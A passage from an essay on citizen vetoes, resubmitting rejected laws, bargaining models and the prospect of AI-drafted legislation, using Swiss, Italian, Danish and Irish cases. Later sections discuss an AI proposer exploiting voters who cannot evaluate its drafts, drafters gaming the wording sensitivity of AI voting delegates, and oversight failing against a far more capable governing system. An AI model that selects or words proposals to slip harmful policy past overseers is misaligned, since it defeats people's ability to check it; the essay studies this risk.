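A school budget is much easier to redraft than a pension system. Voters decide on one number, and a board that loses can propose a smaller one without the agreement of two chambers of parliament. The board also has a deadline, because the schools are supposed to open in the fall. Until the safety net of 1987, many boards also had a fallback that was too low to keep the schools open. Swiss lawmakers can take longer because they usually have an old law that still works tolerably well.

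Quick repeats can encourage a board to ask for too much at first. Suppose a board is certain to win a budget of 120 but has only a 40 percent chance of winning 140. If it has a single vote and the fallback is very low, it should propose 120. If it has two votes, it can try 140 and return with 120 after a defeat, for an average of

$$0.4 \times 140 + 0.6 \times 120 = 128.$$

Ladha and colleagues accordingly expected a board to plan a series of falling proposals. In their model, the larger budget has a chance of passing because turnout varies, and more supporters of high spending may happen to vote on one day than on another. Some first-round defeats in Oregon may therefore have been gambles that boards could lose with little harm. Voters in the model don't anticipate the lower proposals to come, but a voter who did would have more reason to vote No the first time.

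The researchers also looked for signs that boards learned from a defeat. A board that loses badly has evidence that it asked for far too much, so it should cut its next proposal by more than a board that loses narrowly. The researchers found no such pattern, though with only 42 districts that lost a first vote, they could easily have missed a modest effect. A fast second proposal may not be a response to the first vote. With the e-ID, by contrast, officials spent the first 16 months finding out why voters had said No and drafting a law that took account of the answer.

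### What the e-ID delay cost

Suppose the private e-ID would have launched in March 2022, a year after the first vote, and the state e-ID launches in mid-2027, about 5.25 years later. Suppose also that people would have taken up both at the same pace, that both would last indefinitely, and that the fallback, having no e-ID, is worth zero. Both launch dates are guesses, and the discount rate is 5 percent, as in the earlier examples.

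The benefits of an e-ID start small and grow as more people and companies use it, so a constant yearly value would be unrealistic here. Fortunately, the formula doesn't need one. If a delay only shifts the whole stream of benefits to a later date, the share of the total value that people lose is

$$1 - e^{-0.05 \times 5.25} \approx 0.23.$$

Waiting for an equally good e-ID would thus have meant losing 23 percent of the private one's total value. To make up for this, the state e-ID has to be worth about 30 percent more than the private one, because 1 divided by 0.77 is 1.3. If there had been no second referendum and the launch had come nine months sooner, 25 percent more would have been enough. If a redraft had taken only six months, the state e-ID would have had to be worth only 2.5 percent more.

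The 30 percent is probably too high for two reasons. The private e-ID might have been delayed too. And if an e-ID becomes more useful each year because more of life moves online, whether or not Switzerland has one, the missing years were among the least valuable.

Whether the state e-ID was worth the wait depends on how bad the private one would have been. Someone who mainly wanted a convenient way to open a bank account online would probably have preferred a company's e-ID in 2022. Someone who expected companies to misuse the data may have thought the private e-ID was worse than none, in which case the rejection was a gain from the start. The private e-ID would also have become the fallback for any later proposal. Once banks and shops had built their systems around it, its issuers would have had a strong reason to resist a state replacement, and voters who wanted one might have waited well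 past 2027.

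## Does a veto still bind if the proposal can come straight back?

Instead of redrafting a proposal that lost a referendum, a government can try resubmission, which means bringing it back unchanged or nearly so. This avoids most of the consulting and drafting that took years in the e-ID case. Voters get a good law sooner if they rejected it by mistake, but they may also soon have to live under a law they had good reason to reject.

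These two effects are equally large in the cost formula. Suppose a rejected law comes back unchanged, passes, and then stays in force. If it is worth 10 a year more than the old law, the rejection costs about 5 after a wait of six months and 40 after four and a half years, as in the first example. If it is worth 10 a year less, the rejection saves the same amounts. A permanent rejection would cost or save 200.

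Voters can say No again, but the proposer has to win only once. Suppose a law worth 10 a year less than the old one comes back every six months, and turnout and moods vary enough to give it a one-in-ten chance each time. It passes after five years on average, and the veto saves people about 40 of the possible 200. If the proposer had to wait four and a half years between attempts, the veto would save about 143. (A stable majority against the law would defeat it every time, however often it returned.)

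### How Switzerland got summer time

In May 1977, the Swiss government proposed a law that would let it introduce summer time. It thought the energy savings alone were too small to justify the change, but France had adopted summer time in 1976 and Germany was considering it. Five young farmers from the Zurich Oberland started a campaign against the law and collected more than 80,000 signatures. On 28 May 1978, 52.1 percent of voters rejected it. The legal scholars Kley and Seferovic recount these events in *Die Korrektur von negativen Volksentscheiden*.

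On 14 November 1979, the government sent parliament the same text again. It argued that Germany's decision to adopt summer time in 1980 had created a new situation, although it had predicted this in 1977. It also pointed out that citizens could demand another referendum, since it was not using the urgent procedure. But it asked both chambers to pass the law in a single session, which the rules allowed only as an exception. The smaller chamber agreed within weeks. The larger one sent the bill back to its committee by 88 votes to 86, then passed it in the spring of 1980 by 123 to 24.

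Parliament needed about four months for the resubmitted law, compared with eighteen for the redraft of the CO2 Act. The law took effect on 1 January 1981, two years and seven months after the No vote. The rejection probably did little harm, since Germany didn't change its clocks until 1980. That summer Switzerland was a "time island," an hour behind its neighbors.

Nobody forced a second referendum. The Swiss had raised the number of signatures required from 30,000 to 50,000 in September 1977, while the first law was on its way to a vote. The original campaigners didn't try again, although their first total would have been more than enough. Kley and Seferovic think that the higher threshold and the cost of collecting signatures discouraged them. People may also have changed their minds about summer time once the neighboring countries had it, but there is no way to know because the law never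 went back to the voters.

In a more blatant wartime case, 55.7 percent of voters rejected compulsory military training for boys below the age of service on 1 December 1940. Exactly a year later, the government introduced preparatory training under its emergency powers, which left voters no chance to object. The constitutional lawyer Zaccaria Giacometti later described this way of treating No votes by quoting "On corrige la fortune," a card cheat's line from a play by Lessing.

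### What a No vote settles

According to Kley and Seferovic, a No vote legally means only that the particular act parliament passed can never take effect. It doesn't confirm the old law or guarantee that it will last. Swiss courts sometimes protect people who made plans relying on a law, for example by requiring compensation or a transition period, but nobody seems to think this stops parliament from changing the law.

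Constitutions that protect popular decisions usually protect proposals that voters approved. In California, for instance, legislators generally need another popular vote to change a law that voters adopted by initiative. A rejected proposal adds no legal text for such a rule to protect.

Kley and Seferovic nevertheless think that parliament has a political duty to respect a No, and that passing an identical law soon afterward can be an abuse of its rights. Swiss courts can rarely review how parliament makes laws, so this duty depends on politicians restraining themselves. In both of these cases, the politicians considered the policy too important to give up.

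One proposed remedy is an automatic referendum whenever parliament passes a law identical to one that voters rejected and neither the facts nor the legal situation has changed substantially. Opponents would not need money or volunteers to defend a vote they had already won, and only voters could reverse the decision. A member of parliament named Jaeger had suggested something similar during the second debate on summer time.

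This rule seems modest and sensible, but it would be easy to evade. Parliament could change one clause and argue that the new law was not identical. Someone would have to decide whether the facts had changed, and in 1979 the government said they had. The rule also would not prevent a third or fourth attempt, although each would at least have to win a vote.

### Rules that limit a return

The Swiss constitution bars parliament from renewing an urgent law that voters have rejected. The ban dates from 1949, when voters adopted an initiative "for the return to direct democracy" after years in which parliament had declared laws urgent to avoid referendums. It covers only the urgent procedure, so parliament can immediately start work on an ordinary law with the same content.

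The constitution gives no end date for the ban. Sahlfeld argues that parliament should have to wait at least as long as the ordinary procedure would have taken, about two years. An election in the meantime would end the ban sooner, because voters could take candidates' views on urgent laws into account.

Sahlfeld also works out what should count as the same law, using an imaginary urgent law that raises the retirement age to 70. If voters reject it, parliament may try 68, which imposes a smaller burden, but it may not use another method to make the same people retire five years later. Sahlfeld admits that milder versions could lead to unsatisfying "ping-pong" between parliament and the people. Voters' reasons for the No don't matter under this test, because they remain speculative even with surveys.

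A change in circumstances can lift the ban, but only if parliament did not foresee it or had dismissed it as unlikely. By that standard, the government's argument for bringing back summer time would have failed, because the government had already used Germany's plans to justify the first law. Even this fairly strict ban lets the government issue an emergency ordinance with the content that voters rejected, much as it did in 1941.

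Italy has a stronger rule, which its Constitutional Court enforces. In June 2011, Italian voters repealed a law that restricted cities' ability to run local services, including water, through their own companies. That August, 23 days after the official publication of the result, the government adopted new rules by decree, describing them in the title as an adaptation to the referendum. In judgment 199 of 2012, the court struck them down because they restored what voters had repealed.

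The government had argued that it needed to fill the gap left by the repeal, and that the new rules differed from the old ones, most obviously by excluding water. The Court replied that the referendum question had covered almost all local services. The new rules had the same purpose as the old ones, repeated much of their wording, and restricted cities even more. This test is harder to evade than one that applies only to identical texts.

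The ban on restoring a law repealed by referendum lasts until the political situation or the facts change enough to justify bringing the law back. Ferri explains in *Abrogazione popolare e vincolo per il legislatore* that earlier judgments had stated the ban without saying how long it applied, and that the judgment that set this limit was the first to strike down a law for violating it. Ferri thinks the ban can't be permanent, if only because voters may change their minds. But a "change in the political situation" is vague enough that a future government might claim one after every election.

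Enforcement was also slow. The decree had been in force for eleven months when the Court struck it down, and the Court heard the case only because regional governments complained that the new rules reduced their own powers. A limit on resubmission does voters little good if nobody who wants it enforced can go to court. The organizers of a 1993 referendum against public funding of political parties objected when parliament brought some of that funding back as a tax deduction, but the Court turned them away in 1997 because their legal role had ended with the vote.

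The Italian judgment concerned a Yes vote to repeal a law, and a court would have to extend its principle to cover a No vote. But the two votes are much alike, since in both, voters tell parliament that they don't want a particular set of rules.

### When the second vote comes with concessions

Denmark and Ireland have held second votes on European Union treaties after voters rejected them. In each case the treaty itself stayed the same, because changing it would have required the consent of every other member state, but the way it would apply changed.

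| Treaty | First vote | Second vote | What changed in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht, Denmark | June 1992, 50.7% No | May 1993, 56.7% Yes | Denmark could stay out of the single currency, defense cooperation, union citizenship and parts of justice policy |
| Nice, Ireland | June 2001, 53.9% No | October 2002, 62.9% Yes | Declarations on Irish neutrality, and a ban in the Irish constitution on joining a common EU defense |
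| Lisbon, Ireland | June 2008, 53.4% No | October 2009, 67.1% Yes | Every country kept its own member of the European Commission, and Ireland got guarantees on taxes, abortion and neutrality |

The Danish No clearly had lasting effects. Denmark later ratified the treaty, but with exemptions that the No had made possible. Danes kept their exemption from the single currency when they rejected the euro in 2000, and in 2015 they refused to loosen the one on justice policy. They gave up the exemption from defense cooperation only in 2022, again by referendum.

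The concessions on Nice were smaller, since the treaty did not require Ireland to give up its neutrality. Turnout seems to have mattered more. About 530,000 people voted No both times, while Yes votes doubled from roughly 450,000 to 900,000. Only about a third of the electorate had taken part in the first vote, so the second gave a better picture of what the Irish thought, even though one could see it as a government repeating a vote until it got the answer it wanted.

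An opponent of the treaties might still object that both countries voted again after a No but not after a Yes. The proposers could defend this difference because other countries had begun to rely on the treaty once it was in force. Still, repeating a vote only after a No gives the proposer an advantage, even if each vote is fair.

### Why several votes can be worse for voters than one

Economists have studied a related problem in which one proposer can call several votes in a row, and whatever policy is in force stays if a proposal fails. In one well-known version, a few more votes give the proposer nearly everything, but in another, the prospect of more votes protects the voters. Both results follow from the same small example.

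Diermeier and Fong (2007), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, imagine three legislators who divide ten dollars. The first makes all the proposals and needs one other vote. If nothing passes, the first and second get three dollars each and the third gets four. Nobody can split a dollar, and legislators accept any proposal that leaves them no worse off in the end. A division that passes becomes the new fallback if there is another vote.

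| Number of votes | Proposer | Second member | Third member |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Two, known in advance | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| No fixed end | 4 | 3 | 3 |

With one vote, the proposer keeps the second member at three dollars and takes everything from the third. This is the take-it-or-leave-it model again.

With exactly two votes, the third member can see that rejecting the first proposal will lead to that same outcome in the second vote, leaving the third member with nothing. That member therefore has no reason to reject a first proposal that leaves the second member with nothing too, so the proposer can get all ten dollars. If members voted no whenever they were indifferent, the proposer could win the third member's vote with one dollar.

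When bargaining has no fixed end, the second member rejects the division of seven, three and zero dollars, despite getting three dollars from it. If it passed, the third member would have nothing left to lose, and the proposer could use that member's support to take the second member's three dollars in a later vote. The second member therefore protects the third member's share. The proposer does worse than with a single vote, and in Diermeier and Fong's model would rather give up the power to propose again.

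The two-vote result is a simple case of a theorem in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022). The paper assumes a known number of rounds of voting, after which the last approved policy takes effect. With enough rounds, the proposer gets its favorite policy, or something very close to it, whatever the original fallback was. This holds if, for every policy except the proposer's favorite, there is an alternative that both the proposer and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues call a choice that meets this condition "manipulable."

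Dividing money is always manipulable in this sense. The proposer needs only three rounds of voting to get everything, even if each proposal needs a two-thirds majority. A choice about three or more separate issues is almost always manipulable too, even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the proposer wants something far from what any of them want. In each proposal, the proposer can trade one issue against another to win over a different majority.

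A choice about a single amount usually isn't manipulable. In the school-budget example, where the fallback was zero and the median voter wanted 100, the agency could get 200 with one vote. More rounds of voting wouldn't get it a larger budget, because a majority prefers 200 to anything higher. Voters wouldn't gain from the extra rounds either, because the agency would ask for 200 again in the last one.

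Proposers can escape this limit by adding other issues to the proposal. Ali and colleagues find that this can help the proposer even when it already has what it wants on the added issue. This is a reason to worry about laws with many parts, beyond the usual complaint that voters have to accept provisions they dislike.

The results differ mainly because of the deadline. If everyone knows which vote is the last, the proposer can threaten what it will do then. If there is almost always another chance, the proposer can't make that threat, and an approved policy lasts only if the proposer can't improve on it later. Diermeier and Fong also assume that policies come in indivisible units and that members respond only to the policy in force, not to how the proposer treated them earlier. Ali and colleagues point out that a proposer without a natural deadline would benefit from inventing one. A sunset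 default already provides one, and a broad law close to expiry could give a proposer both the deadline and the range of issues it needs.

In the basic versions of both models, the proposer can return after a Yes as well as after a No. But Ali and colleagues show that the outcome in their model is the same if the first Yes ends the matter and only a No leads to another vote, which is closer to a citizen veto in a referendum.

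A more serious problem is that the protection Diermeier and Fong describe depends on the second member looking ahead and turning down an offer that seems acceptable today. If that member considered only the proposal at hand, the proposer would get seven dollars and then ten. But the power that Ali and colleagues describe doesn't depend on foresight, because the same series of proposals also works on voters who never look ahead. Few people vote on a law with the next two votes in mind, so their pessimistic result seems more likely to hold outside the model.

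Neither model explains what happened with summer time. In both, nobody gets tired, runs out of money or fails to collect signatures, and a proposer who foresees everything has no need to lose a vote first. The models leave out the power a government gains by wearing its opponents down.

### Is a veto that only delays enough?

Whether delay is enough depends on what a veto is for. Philip Pettit offers one answer in *Republican Freedom and Contestatory Democratization* (1999) and *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000), which compare popular control of government to writing and editing a text. People have authorial control collectively and only indirectly, by electing those who make the laws. They have editorial control when each of them can challenge a law or decision and get a proper hearing.

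Pettit wants both elections and editing because they prevent different mistakes. Elections push politicians to find policies that serve people's common interests, but the same government may also pass laws that serve only some people. Editing is supposed to catch those laws. If an AI wrote the policy, the public would not elect its author and would have to rely more on editing.

A citizen veto resembles editing in that voters can strike out a text but not write one, but Pettit's editors don't have a veto. They can force a review by a body that all sides could accept as impartial, such as a court or tribunal, and they may lose. Pettit rejects individual vetoes because anyone who did well under the existing rules could use one to block reform. His editors are still more powerful than Swiss voters in one way, because one person can bring a challenge, while a referendum needs a majority. Even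 a veto that bound parliament forever would not help a minority that lost the vote.

There is a good case that a veto that only delays a proposal meets Pettit's standards. If an editor needs only the power to make an author reconsider, voters have at least that power when their No forces the government to explain itself, try again and face another possible vote. The Danish exemptions show that reconsideration can produce real changes even when the main text stays the same. A final veto might be worse by Pettit's standards, since it could leave some people under an old law that harms them because a narrow majority once rejected its replacement.

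The case against starts from Pettit's account of control in *On the People's Terms* (2012). He argues that people's influence over government must not depend on the government's willingness to go along with it. It should also be effective enough that those who lose can attribute the result to bad luck rather than to somebody's power over them. A government that can resubmit the same text until it passes can simply wait instead of responding to objections, and its opponents' influence then depends on how long they can keep paying for campaigns. The review is also hardly impartial, because the parliament that wrote the law decides whether the objections to it have merit.

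The second argument seems right about summer time but wrong about Maastricht. The Swiss government answered the 1978 vote with the same text and an argument it had already used, and opponents would have needed 50,000 signatures to say No again. Danish voters got a different arrangement and an automatic second vote on it. A veto that only delays can therefore meet Pettit's standard if the proposer has to address the objections and if saying No is no harder the second time. Kley and Seferovic's automatic referendum would secure the second condition. The first is harder to write into law, because a court can compare two texts more easily than it can judge whether the new one addresses the objections to the old one.

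## How far can AI drafting shorten the delay?

The Swiss parliament passed a new e-ID law about 46 months after the first e-ID vote. Much of that time went into research, consultation and drafting, which governments now hope to speed up with AI.

### What governments have announced

In April 2025, the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved an AI system that will connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services and regularly suggest changes. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the system would speed up lawmaking by up to 70 percent, from research to enactment. In November 2026, the government was still developing it. Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, repeated the 70 percent as a target and hoped to open the system to officials and legislators in 2027, according to *مريم الحمادي* (2026), a report in the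 Dubai newspaper Al Bayan.

The target would cut the e-ID's 46 months to 14 if it means that lawmaking takes 70 percent less time, or to 27 if it means that lawmaking becomes 1.7 times as fast. The government may not want to speed up lawmaking that much, since, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, its white paper puts "legislative coherence and clarity" ahead of "faster law."

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. Complex rules can take months or years to write. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to draft a rule, and that a rule could go from idea to White House review in 30 days. At a demonstration the month before, the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing.

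| Program | Claimed saving | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Up to 70% faster lawmaking | System still in development in November 2026 |
| US Department of Transportation | A draft in 20 minutes, ready for White House review in 30 days | By January 2026, one unpublished aviation rule and a demonstration |

Neither program's claim rests on a measured saving. In the American demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself, as one staff member recalled. (Models have improved a lot since then, so this is weak evidence about what they can draft now.)

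Other American agencies use AI mostly to deal with public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, analyzes comments with a generative tool, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Ascher (2026) notes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that the Treasury has reported a tool that also picks out regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. Former officials warn that courts may overturn rules made this way. An agency that loses in court may have to start again, which could easily take longer than drafting the rule without AI would have.

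Neither the Emirati nor the American program gives citizens a veto. Specialists will review the Emirati system's drafts, and Americans can comment on a proposed federal rule but not vote on it. Swiss citizens, however, could already challenge an AI-drafted law, because the optional referendum covers laws that parliament passes, regardless of who or what drafted them.

### Which stages can go faster

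AI can help at every stage between a No vote and a working replacement, but most stages also include work that takes people time.

| Stage | What AI can speed up | What people still need time for |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of the objection | Sorting comments and survey answers | Finding out what opponents would accept |
| Drafting | Most of the writing | Checking the text |
| Consultation | Summarizing replies | Reading the draft and agreeing on a reply |
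| Legislative decision | Preparing amendments | Debate and bargaining |
| Signature gathering | Finding likely supporters | Organizing a challenge without much money |
| Campaign and vote | Explaining the proposal | Hearing both sides |
| Implementation | Writing and testing software | Training staff, settling complaints |

If everything before parliament's vote on the second e-ID law had been instantaneous, about 9 of the 55 months between the two referendums would still have remained. Signature collection and the campaign exist to give people time, and faster drafting is no reason to shorten them.

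Voters also have to wait for an e-ID to launch after they approve it. If it launches in mid-2027, the whole wait will have been about 75 months. Instant drafting and debate would have cut that to 29. To make up for the wait, the state e-ID would then have had to be worth about 7 percent more than the private one, instead of 30 percent. This assumes that the launch would have gone neither better nor worse in 2023, before the advances in AI that led the government to postpone it.

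Switzerland's second summer time law needed no drafting, because the government resubmitted the old text, and it faced no second referendum. It still took effect more than 13 months after the resubmission. Before resubmitting, the government had waited a year and a half after the No vote for a reason to try again, and AI would not have shortened that wait.

Finding out why voters rejected a proposal is hard to automate. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that AI summaries tend to make people sound more united than they are and to drop unusual views. This would matter a great deal after a vote like Switzerland's 2017 pension referendum, when the right thought the reform too generous and the far left thought it too harsh. A summary that reported "concerns about fairness" would be accurate but useless, because it would hide that the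 two groups objected for opposite reasons.

AI may not speed up bargaining much either. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Andy Hall describes a small experiment in which AI agents with different goals had to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, while they got almost nothing done. Better-designed agents would presumably do better, and we can't infer from one experiment how a human parliament with AI assistants would fare. But the experiment does show that a process can take longer when text is easy to produce.

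### How cheap a veto could become

With a gap of 10 a year between the proposal and the fallback, voters lose about 41 over a wait of 55 months and about 7 over a wait of nine months. If parliament kept a full year for consultation and debate, the wait would be 21 months and the loss about 17, less than half of what it is now. Voters could then reject a law over one bad clause with less harm to themselves, and would have less reason to give in to a proposer who threatens them with a bad fallback.

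A government could go further and have an AI system prepare several redrafts before the vote, one for each of the main objections. After a No, officials would still need to find out which objection had decided the vote, but a redraft addressing it would already be written. This would work best for bills like the Swiss one on tax deductions for children, where parliament mostly had to delete the unpopular half.

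AI drafting would work badly where people disagree about values. Hall is optimistic about AI in politics but concedes that many political problems come from conflicts that "no amount of intelligence can undo." Swiss voters have turned down a lower conversion rate for occupational pensions three times. The dispute is over how much income future pensioners should give up, and a better-written bill would still have to set that amount.

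A fast redraft that doesn't address the disagreement may be rejected again. Suppose that a redraft every nine months has a 10% chance of passing, while a redraft every 21 months, including a year of consultation and debate, has a 50% chance. If the government keeps trying until one passes, the expected delay cost is about 55 with the fast redrafts and 31 with the slower ones.

However, the comparison favors speed unless the difference in quality is large. The fast redrafts become the better option once each has more than a one-in-five chance of passing. This comparison leaves out the burden that repeated votes place on voters and the advantage a proposer gains by wearing opponents down.

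### Voters' attention

An AI system can write many more laws than people can read. From 2015 to 2021, the Swiss parliament passed about 57 laws and decrees a year that could be put to a referendum, and opponents forced a vote on about four of them. If AI allowed parliament to pass ten times as many, and opponents challenged the same share, voters would face about 40 of these votes a year. More likely, opponents would let most of the laws through unread. Voters would keep their veto, but in practice it would apply to a much smaller share of what the government did.

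Zerzan seems to have wanted this volume. ProPublica quotes him saying that the department didn't need "a very good rule" and was "flooding the zone." The department had lost almost 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people to check the drafts.

Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, argues that agencies should use AI only as fast as their staff can review its work, and not at all for tasks where checking the answer takes as long as producing it. For example, a lawyer can check whether a rule fits one court decision, but would struggle to check a claim that it fits every relevant decision. Part of this argument depends on how often models make mistakes, and that part will weaken as models become more reliable. But even if a law contains no mistakes, voters still need to decide whether they want it, so their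 attention would remain scarce. A cap on the number of proposals a year would protect their attention better than a limit on how quickly anyone may write them.

The alternative is to give voters AI help of their own. Hall imagines automated delegates that follow politics for each citizen and suggest how to vote. In another of his experiments, an AI system reproduced professional advisers' recommendations on shareholder votes quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could flip its advice. If a delegate has this weakness, a drafter who can test thousands of wordings will find ones that get it to recommend the proposal. Hall also points out that the company running a delegate can change the delegate's behavior at any time, which is a serious problem if the same company supplies the system that writes the laws.

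### When voters can't evaluate the proposal

Most of the models so far assume that voters know what a proposal would do. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) studies what happens when voters may not know. The paper doesn't discuss AI, but its assumptions fit a proposer that understands policy much better than the people who must approve it.

In the model, a proposer privately learns which policies are viable and proposes one. A responder then approves it or keeps the status quo, and a rejection is final. With some probability, the responder is informed and can see what the proposal is worth to both sides. Otherwise, the responder knows only that the proposer chose it from a set of options.

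In Ali and colleagues' main example, each viable policy has a value *x*, drawn at random from an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The proposer gets *x* from the policy and the responder gets 2 − *x*. Both get zero from the fallback, so both gain from the roughly 86 percent of policies with *x* below 2. An uninformed responder would accept a policy picked at random, because it would give the responder 1 on average.

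But the proposer does the picking. If the responder is never informed, the proposer will always offer the policy with the highest *x*. When there are *K* viable policies, the average value of the highest is

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{K}.$$

With three policies this is 1.83, so the responder expects to gain 0.17 and accepts. With four it is 2.08, so the responder expects to lose and refuses. The responder stops cooperating when the proposer has one more option, even though most of the options would still benefit both of them.

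Now suppose there are eight viable policies and a one-in-four chance that the responder is informed. If uninformed responders always accepted, the proposer would too often try to get a harmful policy past them. If they always refused, the proposer would gain nothing by trying, and it would be safe to accept. The only equilibrium is for uninformed responders to accept some of the time, in this case about 17 percent. That is just enough distrust to keep the proposer fairly honest. The proposer offers a policy that benefits both sides in about 84 percent of cases, but the responder approves only about a third of the proposals:

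$$0.25 \times 0.84 + 0.75 \times 0.17 \approx 0.34.$$

Each of the responder's rejections is reasonable, yet both sides lose most of what they could have gained. The responder's average payoff is 0.10, compared with 0.53 if the proposer could make a binding promise to offer only mutually beneficial policies.

This problem gets worse as the number of viable policies grows. The proposer offers a mutually beneficial policy almost every time, but the approval rate in the example falls toward 25 percent because only informed responders still say Yes. The proposer can now find a policy that barely benefits the responder, so an uninformed responder has little to gain and a lot to lose by trusting the proposer. An AI system that can find thousands of workable drafts would face the same problem, unless voters had good reason to believe that it shared their aims.

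Ali and colleagues also consider a proposer who searches for policies over time. In one example, doubling the speed of the search reduces the proposer's payoff by 44 percent and the responder's by 35 percent, although both wait less. A faster proposer can hold out for a policy that suits it better, so the responder trusts it less. Greater speed doesn't always hurt the responder in this model.

### What distrust means for the fallback

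When an uninformed responder rejects a good proposal, the fallback applies. If the fallback is an adequate existing law, the damage is limited. But if the existing law expires, people lose it because they couldn't tell whether its replacement was good.

A harsh fallback can also make responders accept proposals they are right to distrust. In the version with eight policies and a responder who is never informed, the proposer's favorite policy leaves the responder with an average of 2 − 2.72 = −0.72. The responder refuses if rejection keeps the old law, which is worth zero, but should accept if rejection ends the old law and leaves the responder with −1. The responder then goes from never approving to always approving, and ends up worse off than under the old law. If the fallback was bad enough, a high approval rate would therefore be poor evidence that people trusted an AI proposer.

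Because a rejection ends the game, the model can't show directly what a fast redraft would do, but it suggests that speed may not help when voters said No because they couldn't evaluate the text. These voters have no particular clause in mind, so an official can learn much less from them than from voters who rejected a private e-ID because they wanted a state one. The AI system could redraft the proposal overnight and be no closer to a Yes, because voters who couldn't evaluate the first version won't be able to evaluate the next one either.

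The 34 percent approval rate isn't a forecast for real referendums. Swiss voters approve about four in five of the laws that opponents challenge, though few can have studied every text. They can follow parties and associations they trust, which an uninformed responder in the model cannot do. It is unclear whether those groups could evaluate an AI system's proposals. Rost argues that if the governing system were far more capable than people, checks on power that normally work independently would start to fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the system. In that case, adding a court or an expert committee might not make voters better informed.

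Ali and colleagues examine several remedies, including raising the chance that the responder is informed. This helps both sides at first, and it hurts the proposer only once uninformed responders already accept everything. A proposer with many drafts would therefore have its own reasons to explain them well.

Choosing at random among the viable policies also helps. In the example with eight policies, it raises the proposer's average payoff from 0.58 to 0.90 and the responder's from 0.10 to 1.03, which shows how much of the loss comes from the proposer's freedom to select. But few people would want their laws chosen by lottery, and someone would have to make sure that the proposer hadn't filled the list with its favorites. The result also requires that the average viable policy be good for voters.

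The third remedy is to require a menu of proposals instead of one. If the responder is never informed, requiring two options means the responder can still trust the proposer with up to six viable policies instead of three. But a short menu can reduce approval when the proposer has many policies to choose from. With eight policies and a one-in-four chance of an informed responder, a menu of two lowers the approval rate from about a third to a quarter, because the proposer can include one decent option for informed responders and one harmful option in case an uninformed one picks it.

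When there are many viable policies, the menu in this example has to contain more than about 37 percent of them to win over uninformed responders. An AI system with 1,000 viable drafts would have to publish about 370. Nobody would read that many, but the model's responder doesn't need to, because a random pick from such a long menu is good enough on average.

### Proposals for AI in direct democracy

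The political scientist David Altman expects AI to make citizen-initiated votes cheaper and more frequent, because it can draft legal texts, find likely signatories and tailor messages to each voter. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), he argues that this would also destroy the shared debate that makes such votes worth having. He proposes labels on AI-generated political content, penalties for fake grassroots campaigns, and a compulsory cooling-off period between the day an initiative qualifies and the vote.

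Altman's main illustration is an invented campaign in 2029, supplemented by real votes that governments rushed, such as Qatar's constitutional referendum of November 2024, held only weeks after it was announced. These votes support a cooling-off period, but AI isn't needed to explain them, and governments initiated them rather than citizens. The loss from a cooling-off period is small in any case. With a gap of 10 a year, three additional months add a loss of about 2.5.

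If collecting signatures cost less, citizens could challenge more laws. Opponents of summer time, for example, might have managed a second campaign in 1980. But more challenges would also delay more laws. If the share of Swiss laws that face a referendum tripled from 7 to 21 percent, and each vote added six months, the average law would take effect less than a month later than it does now. That average delay seems small, but it would fall mainly on the most important laws.

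Weinberg is more hopeful than Altman and wants AI to help far more people take part in public consultations. Fort Collins, Colorado, for example, used AI to analyze more than 4,000 long replies about a disputed piece of land. This shows that a small government can process that much text, but not that the analysis was accurate. Weinberg therefore proposes independent tests of whether such tools preserve minority views as well as human readers do, and would bar tools that fail these tests from public use. Participants should also be able to see and correct how the system classified their replies. After a No vote, that would let opponents check whether officials had understood their objection before anyone started redrafting.

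Hall recommends trying AI delegates first where failure would do little harm, and mentions school-board meetings as one possibility. School-budget votes could also provide measurements that the announcements about AI drafting lack. In some places, boards hold another vote within weeks of a defeat, so researchers could compare boards that redraft with AI to those that don't. They could record how long each takes, whether the second budget passes, and whether it addresses what voters disliked about the first.

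## Who should set the fallback, and can voters choose it?

So far, proposers have had to take the fallback as given. If a proposer can also change the fallback, the power to veto may have little practical effect.

An agency that sets the fallback itself can decide the result before anyone votes. In the school budget example, the median voter wants 100, and a fallback of 80 limits the agency to 120. If the agency wants 160, it can set the fallback at 40, and voters will approve 160 because 40 is no closer to the 100 the median voter wants. It can also set the fallback at 160 and get that amount whether voters say Yes or No. An agency that wanted to cut the budget to 50 could do so just as easily with a fallback of 150.

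### Who fixes the rule

A constitution can prevent the proposer from setting the fallback, because its drafters write the rule before anyone knows which proposals it will affect. But any mistakes in the rule last a long time. In Oregon, tax bases from 1916 still determined seventy years later how much some school districts could levy after a failed vote.

A constitution can also let the proposer choose between rules. The Swiss parliament decides whether a law is urgent, and therefore whether citizens vote on it before or after it takes effect. In the canton of Bern, laws used to take effect only if voters approved them or nobody forced a referendum. In March 2024, about three-quarters of voters agreed to let urgent laws apply at once, with the popular vote afterward (The Swiss Times, *Canton of Bern can introduce urgent legislation*, 2024). The cantonal parliament needs a two-thirds majority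 to use this procedure, so a government with a narrow majority can't switch rules without votes from its opponents.

A legislature is a reasonable choice to set the fallback if somebody else writes the proposals. For AI-authored policy, legislators could set the reversion rule and leave the AI system to draft within it. They would have to check any end dates and transitional clauses the system writes into a law, because these set the fallback for a later vote.

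Voters can choose the rule in advance, as Oregonians did when they adopted the safety net. If the law allows it, they can also choose between several texts on the day of the vote, but either way they depend on whoever writes the options.

### Decisions that name the next fallback

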